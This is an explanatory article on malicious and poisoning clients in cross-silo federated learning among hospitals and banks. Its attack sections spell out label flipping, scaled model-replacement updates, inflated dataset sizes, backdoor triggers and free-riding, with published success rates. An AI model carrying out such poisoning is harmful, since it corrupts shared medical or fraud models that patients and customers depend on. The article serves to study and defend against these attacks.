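# Malicious and poisoning clients in cross-silo federated learning: detection and exclusion

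## What is cross-silo federated learning, and what does the server see?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several owners keep to themselves. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them into one shared model. The term comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). In the cross-silo form, the owners are organisations such as hospitals or banks, and each one is called a client or silo.

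Organisations use cross-silo federated learning when they want to train a model on all their data but cannot pool it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) names confidentiality and the law as the usual obstacles. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists cost as another obstacle to pooling medical records.

Several such federations are now running. In the Cancer AI Alliance, four American cancer centres (Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins) are running eight pilot projects (Fred Hutch, 2026). One trains a model to identify patients whose bone metastases doctors should irradiate early. Each centre trains on roughly 70% of its patient data and keeps the rest for testing. DataTools4Heart, a European cardiology project, began testing its platform on real patient records at seven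 hospitals in 2026 (ICT&health, *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*). Banks are at an earlier stage. Swift, the payments-messaging cooperative, ran experiments with 13 financial institutions on ten million artificial transactions. The federated model caught twice as many known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data (Swift, 2025).

### One round of training

A model contains many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training means changing them so that the model makes fewer errors on a set of examples. Federated training does this in rounds. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, divide a round into four steps:

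1. The server sends every client the current shared model. In the first round its parameters are random numbers.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data. It takes the examples in small batches, works out for each batch which change to the parameters would reduce the error, and moves the parameters a short way in that direction. It may go through its whole dataset once or several times.
3. Each client sends the server its update, the difference between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received.
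4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

The rounds go on until the model stops improving or the federation reaches a limit it set beforehand.

The standard way to do step 4 is federated averaging, the rule of McMahan and colleagues, in which each client's weight is proportional to the size of its dataset:

new model = old model + (n₁/n)·Δ₁ + (n₂/n)·Δ₂ + … + (n_K/n)·Δ_K

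Here K is the number of clients, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of examples client k trained on, and n is the total number of examples across all clients. McMahan and colleagues average the clients' trained models instead of their updates, which gives the same result because all clients start from the same parameters and the averaging weights add up to one.

The weights are justified because, if each client takes a single step on all its data, the weighted average is exactly the step one computer would have taken on the pooled data. With many local steps this equality no longer holds, and averaging two neural networks could in principle give a useless one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when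 they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending all clients the same model.

Brain scans from three real hospitals can serve as a worked example. They form one of the datasets that Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues (2022), in *FLamby*, collected for research on cross-silo learning. The hospitals hold 311, 181 and 74 scans, 566 in all, so their weights are 54.9%, 32.0% and 13.1%. Suppose (the values are invented) that one parameter stands at 0.500 and that the hospitals' updates to it are +0.10, +0.04 and −0.20. The server computes

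(311 × 0.10 + 181 × 0.04 + 74 × (−0.20)) / 566 = 23.54 / 566 ≈ 0.042

and sets the parameter to 0.542. With equal weights it would have gone down, to 0.480. The smallest hospital pulled the other way and the two larger ones outweighed it.

If the smallest hospital reports 740 scans when it has 74, its weight rises to 60% and the parameter drops to 0.411. The formula includes no check on the update or the dataset size, so the server accepts both as reported. McMahan and colleagues recognized that a working system would have to deal with clients that send corrupted updates, but they left the problem outside the scope of their paper.

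### Organisations instead of phones

Most research on federated learning has dealt with the cross-device form, in which the clients are phones and other small devices. The table follows the comparison by Avent and colleagues. Other papers give similar numbers of clients for cross-silo learning. Cyffers and colleagues give a range of 2 to 50, and *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives 2 to 100.

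| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | about 2 to 100 organisations | up to 10 billion devices |
| Clients in one round | normally all of them | about 50 to 5,000 |
| Participation over the whole training | every round | probably once per device |
| Identity | the server can address each client by name | no client identifiers |
| Dropouts | rare | 5% or more of the devices in a round |

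The number of clients matters most to an attacker. In a federation of ten equally large hospitals, one corrupted hospital supplies a tenth of every average. In a round with 1,000 equally weighted phones, one corrupted phone supplies a thousandth, and only if the server selects that phone for the round. Even with only a million phones and 5,000 places per round, the chance of selection is 1 in 200. An attacker therefore needs to control many phones, but may need only one client in a cross-silo federation. Having few clients also makes defense harder, because most ways of spotting a bad update compare it with the others. With three hospitals, the server has very little to compare, and if there are only two clients and they disagree, there is no majority.

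Permanent membership helps both a malicious client and the server. A client that takes part in every round can spread its interference over hundreds of rounds, and because it receives each new version of the shared model, it can see how its last update affected it. The server accumulates a long record of what each client has sent and can notice when a client's behaviour changes. It has no such record for phones. McMahan and colleagues suggested that phones could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor, because the server can average updates without knowing who sent them. This improves privacy but prevents the server from excluding a client that repeatedly sends malicious updates.

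The defender benefits more clearly from knowing who the members are and having contracts with them. An attacker can't enrol many fake hospitals in a federation whose members know each other, so it must corrupt a real member, from the inside or by breaking into its systems. When an update looks wrong, the server's operator can telephone the hospital, ask for its logs and, as a last resort, invoke the contract. TechTarget reports that the members of the Cancer AI Alliance work under a unified technical and legal structure. Huang and colleagues think organisations are less likely than phones to fall under an adversary's control, but Avent and colleagues point out that members may be business competitors, which gives some of them a motive to attack that phone owners lack.

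Reliability makes a smaller difference. When one phone in twenty drops out of every round, the server can't infer anything from a missing update. It is unusual for a bank with a stable connection to miss a round or answer hours late, but the cause is more likely to be maintenance than an attack.

### Why honest updates differ

Even if every client follows the protocol, their updates will differ because their data differ. Differences in data across clients are called heterogeneity, or non-IID data (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed"). Each hospital's data follow their own joint distribution P(x, y), where x is an input, such as a scan, and y is its label, such as a diagnosis. Avent and colleagues classify the differences by which part of the distribution varies.

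Differences between scanners change P(x), because two machines produce different images of the same anatomy. Differences between patient populations change P(y), because a cancer centre sees a larger share of tumours than a general hospital does. Differences in labelling habits change P(y | x), the label that a given scan receives. If one hospital's radiologists call a borderline nodule suspicious and another's call it harmless, the two hospitals will push the shared model in opposite directions on the same image. These labelling differences make attackers harder to detect, because falsifying labels also changes P(y | x).

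Data from real hospitals combine all of these differences. For microscope slides of tissue, Cyffers and colleagues list patient demographics, staining, slide storage and digitisation as sources of difference, and add that others may be unknown. ICT&health also describes missing information and inconsistent coding in the records DataTools4Heart uses, and the project has adapted its software to catch coding errors earlier. The distributions can also shift during training, for instance when a hospital replaces a scanner, so an abrupt change in a client's updates may have an innocent cause.

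Few researchers have access to a working federation, so most divide a public dataset unevenly among simulated clients, usually with a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw from this distribution is a list of proportions that add up to one, here the share of each class in one client's data. A parameter α controls how uneven the division is. As α grows without limit, all clients get the same mix of classes, and as α approaches zero, each client holds a single class (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019, *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*). In the common form of the draw, α is the parameter for every class. With ten classes, each class then makes up 10% of a client's data on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points at α = 5, 12 points at α = 0.5 and 24 points at α = 0.05.

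Papers use α in different ways. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses the common form and treats α = 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by each class's overall share, so with ten equally frequent classes their α = 5 is equivalent to α = 0.5 in the common form. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) instead uses the draw to divide each class among the clients, which also makes the clients' datasets unequal in size. At α = 0.05, its clients held only two or three classes each. A claim that a defence works "on non-IID data" therefore means little without the value of α and the form of the draw.

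Differences between clients' data can damage a model without any attacker, so poor accuracy is weak evidence of sabotage. Hsu and colleagues divided 50,000 small photographs in ten classes among 100 clients. In the most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, against 86.0% for a model trained on the pooled data. Adding server momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' updates forward, raised accuracy to 76.9%. Only 5 to 40 of the clients took part in each round, so these figures do not apply directly to six hospitals that take part in every round.

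Another limitation of a Dirichlet split is that it varies only how often each class occurs, so the simulated hospitals all share one scanner and one labelling habit. A natural split instead divides a dataset by where or how people collected the data. The FLamby collection has seven medical datasets with natural splits. Most are divided by hospital or group of hospitals, and one, of lung scans, is divided by scanner manufacturer. Outside medicine, *FedP3E* (Darwish, Abdelsalam and colleagues, 2025) lists a malware dataset that researchers split by the device that produced the network traffic.

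Natural splits are more realistic but have few clients. The FLamby datasets have between two and six clients each, often of very unequal size. In the skin cancer dataset, the largest hospital holds 12,413 of 23,247 images. Federated averaging would give that hospital 53% of the weight, so a defence that relies on an honest majority by weight would in effect rely on that one hospital being honest.

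### What reaches the server

In each round, the server receives one update from every client, containing one number for each model parameter. Each client also reports how many examples it used, and the server can record when the message arrived. Some federations collect more data, such as the Cancer AI Alliance, whose centres return performance measures along with the model's parameters, according to Fred Hutch. These measures are also self-reported.

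The server can measure the size and direction of a client's update, compare it with other clients' updates and with the same client's earlier ones, and test the resulting model if it has test data. It can also roughly check the dataset size a client reports by how long the client takes to return its update, since training on 10,000 scans takes longer than training on 100, although a client may also finish early because it has a faster computer.

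The server cannot see or count the client's scans and labels, or watch the client's software run. A wrong label affects the update in the same way whether it came from a clerical error or an attack. Much of the literature therefore uses one term, "Byzantine client", for a client that may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction.

Updates can also reveal information about the data they were trained on. McMahan and colleagues note that in a simple text model that only registers which words occur, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* belongs to a line of work that reconstructs training labels from updates. For this reason, some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In the three-hospital example, the server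 would receive the totals 23.54 and 566 and could still raise the parameter to 0.542, but it could not tell that one hospital had sent −0.20.

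## How can a client poison the shared model?

A client trains the shared model on its own records, then sends the server an update and a reported dataset size. An attacker can falsify the records, the update or the reported size. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the records, and the training software, running as intended, turns them into a harmful update. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update itself, which requires control of the client's training software. A false dataset size changes only the weight the server gives the update.

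Plain averaging stops none of these attacks, and most federated-learning software still relies on it. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 platforms and found that only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offer an aggregation rule designed to resist bad updates.

### Where bad updates come from

Bad updates have four sources: a dishonest organisation, an insider, an outsider who tampers with the data an honest organisation collects, and plain error.

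A dishonest organisation controls everything its client does. It may want its competitors to rely on a model whose flaws only it knows, or want to save effort. The *Detailed report on vulnerabilities of existing approaches to an array of attacks* (2024), from the European research project REMINDER, calls the second case free-riding. A free-rider trains on a small part of its data, or sends random noise, and still receives the shared model.

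An insider acts without the organisation's knowledge and can tamper with whatever their job gives them access to. For example, a clerk who enters diagnoses can change labels, and an engineer who maintains the training software can change model updates. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) also lists bribery among the ways an attacker can turn honest participants malicious.

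An outsider may be able to poison the training data without access to the organisation's systems. Banks and hospitals train on data from many customers and patients, and *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) treats these people as a possible source of poisoned data. For example, a fraud ring could steal through accounts whose owners never complain, so that the bank records the thefts as normal payments. Someone could also tamper with a sensor or a laboratory instrument. In these cases, the organisation's update is poisoned even though the organisation is honest and its software works correctly.

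A client can also poison an update by accident. If a script swaps two diagnosis codes while exporting records, the client trains on the same dataset an attacker would have made by swapping them on purpose. The server's operator can therefore infer from a flagged update that something may be wrong at the client, but not whether anyone there is to blame.

### Goals, knowledge and timing

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Suppose ten clients have equal weight and the updates of the nine honest ones add up to S. If the tenth sends −S, the average is zero and the model learns nothing in that round. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan et al., 2021) calls this an extreme case, because the attacker must know the other updates before sending its own. A member of a small federation can't see those updates, but if they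 vary little between rounds, it can estimate their combined effect by subtracting its own contribution from the last change in the shared model. Other untargeted attacks are subtler, such as the mimic attack, which copies one honest client's update so that client's data count more than once.

An untargeted attack can also lower the shared model's accuracy without making the model useless. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Its owners have no benchmark, so they may assume 82% is the best their data allow.

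A targeted attack causes particular errors, such as classifying malignant tumours as benign. A backdoor causes errors only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose, such as scans with a certain mark in the corner. Many papers count backdoors as targeted attacks.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A dishonest organisation receives the current parameters every round, whereas an outsider who plants false records usually doesn't see the model. This affects the timing of attacks, which can be offline, where the attacker corrupts the data once before training starts, or online, where the attacker adapts to each new version of the model.

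Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of the possible combinations practical: offline data poisoning without knowledge of the model, and online model poisoning with full knowledge of it. They reason that anyone who can read the model on a phone has already broken into the phone and could manipulate its updates directly. This reasoning is less convincing for a hospital, where one employee may have permission to read the model and another to change the training software. An insider could conceivably read each new version of the model and adjust false records to it.

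Silos normally train in every round, so even an offline attack influences every round, because the client keeps training on the same corrupted records. Chen and colleagues' objection that many published attacks assume too much about timing therefore does not apply to silos. They consider a server that selects 10% of clients at random each round, and calculate that a given client then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five consecutive rounds.

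### False labels

Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning. The attacker changes the labels but not the inputs, which takes no knowledge of the model or the software. In a targeted version, Tolpegin and colleagues relabel one class as another, for example all aeroplanes as birds. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an untargeted version that changes every label by a fixed rule. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, label y becomes 9 − y. Attackers can also alter the inputs and keep the labels correct, which is called clean-label poisoning. Staff who check only the labels will not find it.

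For the last layer of a classifier, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, write out exactly how a label enters the update. Each class has a parameter, its bias, that raises or lowers the model's score for that class on every input. For a single example, the gradient of the biases is

g = p − e

where p lists the probabilities the model gives to the classes, and e is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. One training step changes the biases by −η·g, where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Suppose a model gives a scan a probability of 10% for healthy, 20% for a benign tumour and 70% for a malignant one (the values are invented). One step then changes the three biases as follows:

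| Label on the scan | Healthy | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant (correct) | −0.1η | −0.2η | +0.3η |
| Benign (false) | −0.1η | +0.8η | −0.7η |

The false label reverses the direction of the change for both tumour classes. It also makes the overall change nearly three times as large, because the model was fairly confident of the right answer.

The formula also keeps every entry between −η and +η and makes each row add up to zero, whatever the scan or label, and the same limits hold for any batch. With plain gradient descent, no dataset, even a falsified one, can move a bias by more than η in one step or raise all the biases at once. Shejwalkar and colleagues make the same point with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is 0 or 1 whatever the data. An attacker who controls the update, however, can put any number in any position.

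An attacker who can only poison a client's data can still make its update larger by adding more examples, because the client then takes more training steps in each pass through its dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten characters, where the update grew as they used more examples with flipped labels.

Tolpegin and colleagues measured the damage from label flipping in an early set of experiments. They divided CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, evenly and at random among 50 simulated participants, five of which trained in each of 200 rounds. The malicious participants relabelled all their dogs as cats. The researchers ran the experiment ten times for each number of attackers. Their main measure was recall, here the share of dog pictures that the final model classified as dogs. Recall fell by 7.9 percentage points when 10% of participants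 were malicious, by 25.4 points at 20%, and by 49.5 points at 30%. At 40%, the model recognised no dogs.

Overall accuracy barely reflected this, falling only from 78.3% to 74.4% when 40% of participants were malicious. Dogs make up a tenth of the test pictures, so each percentage point of dog recall lost lowers overall accuracy by only a tenth of a point. The model also answered "cat" more often and so got more of the real cats right, which offset some of the loss. With 100 classes instead of ten, the drop would be smaller still.

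When the malicious participants took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered by the end of training. But when the last round included at least one malicious participant, the final model's recall for the attacked class was on average 12 points lower than when it included none. A malicious hospital will take part in the last round unless someone has removed it.

These results apply only roughly to silos. Tolpegin and colleagues divided the data evenly, so honest participants had no gaps in their data for an attacker to exploit. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a setup closer to the cross-silo case, in which ten clients held different mixtures of classes and all trained in every round. Label flipping had a strong effect there only when the attacker relabelled most of the data in the targeted class. An outsider who can plant only a few false records would probably achieve little this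 way.

### Scaled updates and false dataset sizes

Averaging weakens a malicious update, but an attacker who controls the update can undo this by multiplication. Suppose ten clients have equal weight and one of them wants to change the model by Δ. It sends 10·Δ, and the server computes

(Δ₁ + … + Δ₉ + 10·Δ) / 10 = Δ + (Δ₁ + … + Δ₉) / 10

The attacker's whole change is now in the average. Late in training, the honest updates are small and largely cancel out, so the new shared model is almost exactly the one the attacker trained. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) named this model replacement. A server can easily detect it by checking the update's size, which is about ten times what it would otherwise be, but attackers who know of such a check can keep their updates below the limit.

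A client can achieve something similar with an update of normal size by overstating the size of its dataset. Suppose four honest clients have 1,000 records each, and a fifth also has 1,000 but claims 6,000. The fifth client then gets 60% of the weight instead of 20%, and its influence relative to each honest client grows sixfold. A server that inspects only the updates would find nothing unusual.

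The obvious remedy is to weight all clients equally, which would return the attacker to 20%. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of standard tests for backdoor attacks, uses equal weights for this reason. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), defenses against malicious clients generally give equal weights to the clients they keep.

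Weighting all clients equally does not protect the model from a client with too little data. Shi and colleagues simulated 20 clients, some honest with 2,500 photographs each and some malicious with only 100. The malicious clients claimed to have 2,500 too, so the server weighted all updates equally. With eight malicious clients, accuracy fell by 20% even though the server used one of two defences. Under the same defences, label flipping and reversing the sign of the updates reduced accuracy by only 2% to 5%. The attackers had not falsified any photographs or labels. Their updates did harm because they came from so few examples, and under equal weights an honest hospital with very few patients could do the same harm. Eight attackers out of 20 is a large share, however, and the loss was smaller with four.

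### Backdoors

Model replacement came out of research on backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 simulated participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, the trigger, as birds. The researchers tried three triggers: green paint, racing stripes and a striped wall behind the car. Immediately after one scaled update in a single round, the model misclassified almost every car with the trigger, while its accuracy on other pictures stayed the same.

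The backdoor weakened over the following rounds as honest participants kept training. The striped wall worked better than the green paint, perhaps because honest participants had more pictures resembling green cars. Poisoning the data without scaling the updates failed to plant a backdoor in a single round. In repeated attacks, controlling 1% of participants and scaling their updates worked as well as controlling 20% and poisoning only their data.

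Overall accuracy does not reveal a backdoor because the trigger is rare. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars among its 60,000 photographs. If the test pictures contain the same proportion, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. Accuracy changes by more than that between rounds without any attack. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which tests backdoors in video anomaly detection models, puts the natural fluctuation at 2 to 3 points when clients have different data. If the attacker invented the trigger, such as a special hat, the test set won't contain it.

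In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) used inputs missing from both the training and the test data, which they call edge cases. In one experiment, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 has no pictures of these planes, so honest clients had no correctly labelled examples to counter the error. The attacker could plant the backdoor with poisoned data alone, without scaling up its model update. When honest clients held half of the Southwest pictures with correct labels, the attack was weaker but still worked fairly well. In a federation of hospitals, an attacker could similarly mislabel a rare disease that appears only in its own records, and the errors would affect the few patients who have it.

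Wang and colleagues also proved that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard in general, even for a defender who knows the correct answer for every input. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, but a defender may still find a particular backdoor.

Much of the early work used settings that favoured the attacker or differed too much to compare. Dao and colleagues therefore repeated several attacks under common conditions, with plain averaging and 10% of clients malicious. The server selected clients at random, and each attack lasted 300 rounds. The table gives the success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. It also gives the number of rounds, out of the 300 after the attack stopped, for which the success rate stayed above 50%.

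| Trigger | Photographs (CIFAR-10): success | Rounds above 50% afterwards | Handwriting (FEMNIST): success | Rounds above 50% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern of pixels | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Pattern split among several attackers | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge cases | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Pattern optimised by the A3FL method | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Pattern optimised by the IBA method | 100% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

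The results vary greatly between the two datasets, so a single success rate is a poor guide to how well a backdoor would work on medical scans or bank transfers. The split pattern did much better in its original paper, which assumed that the server always selects the attackers together. That assumption is true in a cross-silo federation, and Dao and colleagues found the attack more successful when they restored it. The high figures for IBA also overstate the effect of poisoning, because the method searches for patterns that the model already tends to misread. On the photographs, these patterns caused up to 60% misclassification before the attacker sent any poisoned update.

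Model replacement has remained effective. Attackers who scaled their updates and took part in a single round reached 99.4% success on the photographs. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) nevertheless describes gradual attacks as more realistic, because they need no special access to the training process. It adds that a gradual backdoor from only one attacker may fade as honest training overwrites it. A hospital could, however, renew the backdoor every round.

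The ten-client experiment of Perifanis and Pavlidis is the closest of these to a cross-silo federation. They started from a trained model that recognises sketches and let the clients adjust only its last layer, 1.3% of the parameters. The malicious clients poisoned their data but did not tamper with their updates. The backdoor's success rate was 21.9% with three malicious clients, 31.3% with five and only 54.7% with all ten, which suggests that the frozen layers limited it. A federation that trains the whole model might be more vulnerable. The attacks lowered accuracy on clean sketches by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the fluctuation *STAIN-FL* reports without any attack.

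## How likely is poisoning among organisations bound by contract?

The experiments described so far assumed that some clients were malicious. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, examined whether that assumption is realistic and concluded that poisoning is not a major risk for cross-silo federations. They argued that model poisoning could be ruled out and ran experiments to test data poisoning.

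### The sceptical case

To manipulate a bank's updates, an outsider would have to break into professionally maintained systems and stay there for many training rounds. Members could also attack the model, but they would need a strong motive, such as money. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, either several members would have to collude and risk a breach of contract, or one would have to hack the system and risk prosecution. They thought model poisoning so unlikely in this setting that they left it out of their cross-silo tests.

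For data poisoning, they simulated 50 silos that all trained in every round. Each silo collected data from the same number of users, such as bank customers or patients, and a small percentage of the users supplied records with false labels. The researchers either spread these malicious users evenly across the silos or gathered them in a few. In their example, where each silo has up to 50 users, 50 malicious users could be spread one to a silo or fill a single silo. The attacks were all untargeted, and neither arrangement noticeably lowered the model's accuracy, even with plain averaging.

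The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because each malicious user supplied 100 times as much data as the average user. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic that up to 0.1% of users are malicious. At that rate, these users would supply about 9% of all records (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.999)). The result is therefore fairly good evidence that a few dishonest customers can't ruin a model trained by 50 banks.

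### What the tests left out

Many federations have far fewer than 50 members. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, trained a lung-scan model at six German university hospitals and weighted them equally, so one bad hospital would have supplied 17% of every average. The federation in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* had only three sites.

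A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose N clients have equal weight, the honest ones all send the update u, and one bad client sends −u. The average is then

((N − 1)·u − u) / N = (1 − 2/N)·u

With 50 clients, the model moves 96% as far as it would have without the attack, compared with 60% with five clients and 33% with three.

The tests also covered only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a federation with state-of-the-art defences. They leave clean-label poisoning to future work, although they note it becomes relevant if silos inspect their data and remove mislabelled records. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who wants the model to miss one kind of fraud.

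The argument from contracts is harder to test. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo federations at hospitals, banks, software providers and research groups. All of them said their projects run under contracts between organisations with an established relationship. The contracts cover matters such as the training protocol, access to the model and penalties for violations. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the contracts add no defence against an attack, but give members a legal way to retaliate and enough trust to go ahead with the project.

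Retaliation deters only an attacker who expects to be found out. Suppose, for illustration, that sabotage would earn a company €1 million and the penalty is €20 million. The contract deters the company only if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that its partners will catch it and prove what it did. In a federation that averages updates without examining them, the chance may be lower. A dishonest member needs no accomplices or hacking skills, because it already controls its own training software, and an outside intruder is not bound by the members' contract at all.

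Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that large data breaches are short-lived and let intruders steal information but not change the infrastructure. They cite three news stories about collections of stolen passwords, which are weak evidence of how long intruders stay or what they can alter. A short intrusion could also be enough for data poisoning, since records that are falsified once affect every later training round.

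### Competitors who gain from a worse model

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, used a game to analyse the motive that competing members have to make each other's models worse. In its simplest version, N competitors want to estimate the same unknown average. Each sends the server an estimate from its own data, and the server returns the mean of what it receives. The reward of each competitor is

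(average squared error of the others) − λ · (its own squared error)

where λ expresses how much it cares about its own accuracy compared with harming the others.

Suppose five banks want to know the average size of a fraudulent transfer. Each correctly estimates it as 100 from its own data, but one reports 150. The server averages the reports and gets 110. The dishonest bank knows that its lie added 10, so it subtracts 10 and has the right answer, while the squared error of each rival rises from 0 to 100. A bigger lie would have increased the rivals' error further without making the dishonest bank's own answer less accurate.

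Dorner and colleagues proved that the other banks cannot protect themselves sufficiently by giving more weight to their own data, because as long as they use the shared estimate at all, someone gains by distorting it further. The game has no equilibrium in which all manipulations stay finite, so without a change in the rules nobody benefits from taking part. This result depends on a server that accepts any number, whereas in practice someone would question an extreme value such as a million.

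Dorner and colleagues propose a fine in which each member pays C times the squared distance between its report and the mean, and the other members share that payment equally. In the example, the dishonest bank is 40 away from the mean and pays 1,600·C. The other four are each 10 away and pay 100·C each. The dishonest bank receives a quarter of each of these payments, or 100·C in total. Its net cost is 1,500·C and its gain was 100, so honesty is the better choice if C exceeds 1/15. In general, C must exceed 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/3 for three members. No fine works with two members, because both are equally far from the mean and their payments cancel out.

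An honest bank whose fraudulent transfers average 150 would pay the same fine as the liar. In the model, honest members pay nothing on average, but only because their data all comes from the same overall distribution.

Members that don't want to exchange money could use a second scheme, in which the server adds noise to the estimate it returns to a suspicious member. This works only on members that want to use the shared model, because a member that relies entirely on its own data doesn't care about the noise and can lie without limit.

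Kuo and colleagues found that organisations do not actively consider such incentive schemes. They settle concerns about fairness case by case. Interviewees also suggested avoiding the conflict, for example by federating for social good or with companies in other lines of business.

*FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) tested whether attackers can sabotage the shared model and keep a good one for themselves. The attackers sent the server harmful updates while training a private model, which they combined with what they learned from the shared one. The experiments had 50 clients with identically distributed data, and the attackers worked together. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with plain averaging and an attack that makes small changes to each update.

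| Colluding clients | Shared model without attack | Shared model under attack | Attackers' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 61.3% | 50.8% | 53.1% |
| 20 of 50 | 61.3% | 41.4% | 52.2% |

The attackers' models ended up more accurate than the honest clients' models, but less accurate than if everyone had been honest. With 20 colluders, the attackers lost about 9 points of accuracy and their rivals lost about 20. The attack is therefore worthwhile only for a company willing to give up one point of its own accuracy to take 2.2 points from its rivals. With ten colluders, rivals lose only about 1.3 points for each point the attackers give up. A hospital that wants the best possible diagnoses would not make this trade, though a company in a market where only the best model wins customers might.

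The advantage also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, 20 colluders using the same attack finished only 0.4 points ahead of the shared model. Zhang and Ye acknowledge that attackers with unbalanced or unrepresentative data would probably gain less. They did not test a lone attacker, which is more likely in a federation of five companies.

### Clients that contribute nothing

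A free-rider has the simpler motive of getting the shared model without doing the work. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes free-riders that lack data or computing power from those that have both and withhold them. The temptation to free-ride may be greatest for small members. Kuo and colleagues report that clients with the least or poorest data stand to gain the most from a shared model, which is one reason federations tend to form among organisations of similar size.

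A client may also train honestly at first and stop later. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) lists possible reasons, including a smaller computing budget, new priorities, privacy concerns and a change in who competes with whom. Stopping seems more plausible than sabotage, since it takes no ill will and saves money. A contract can oblige a client to train, but the obligation alone doesn't show that the client has done so.

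If one of five equal clients sends an update of zero, the average update shrinks by a fifth and the model learns nothing from that client's data. This is easy to spot. A more careful free-rider sends back the difference between the last two shared models, which looks plausible because the whole federation has just moved in that direction. A free-rider can also train on a handful of records copied many times. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulated this with one free-rider among five clients. The free-rider copied its few records until its dataset reached the average size, so a check on the amount of data would miss it. The proposed method, which scores the updates and flags outliers, could find the free-rider but was less reliable early in training, when it sometimes flagged an honest client.

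Free-riders that start honestly are harder to catch. Nakamura tested an existing detector, WEF-defense, in which each client reports how often each weight in one layer changed by more than the average during its training. The server adds up these counts over all rounds and looks for clients whose totals differ from the rest, so a client's early honest training hides its later free-riding. In the tests, 30% of the clients trained honestly for two rounds and then began copying the last change in the shared model. The detector's average F1 score, which is 1 if it catches every free-rider and flags no honest clients, ranged from 0.10 to 0.78 depending on the dataset and how the clients' data differed.

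Nakamura's own detector evaluates each round separately. The server calculates the counts a client would report if it had merely copied earlier shared models, and treats reported counts that closely match these as suspicious. It also compares the clients with each other. The average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings, even though the free-riders forged their counts. The method assumes that fewer than half of the clients are free-riders.

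### Faults in working federations

Reports from working federations describe faulty data more clearly than malicious intent. The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS) trained a model to outline brain tumours using scans from 71 clinical sites, according to *OpenFL*, which describes the software it used. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports that some sites, such as Site 48, supplied wrong labels. During training, the organisers could identify only the faults that clearly lowered the shared model's validation score. They found subtler faults after training by looking for sites where the model did unusually badly.

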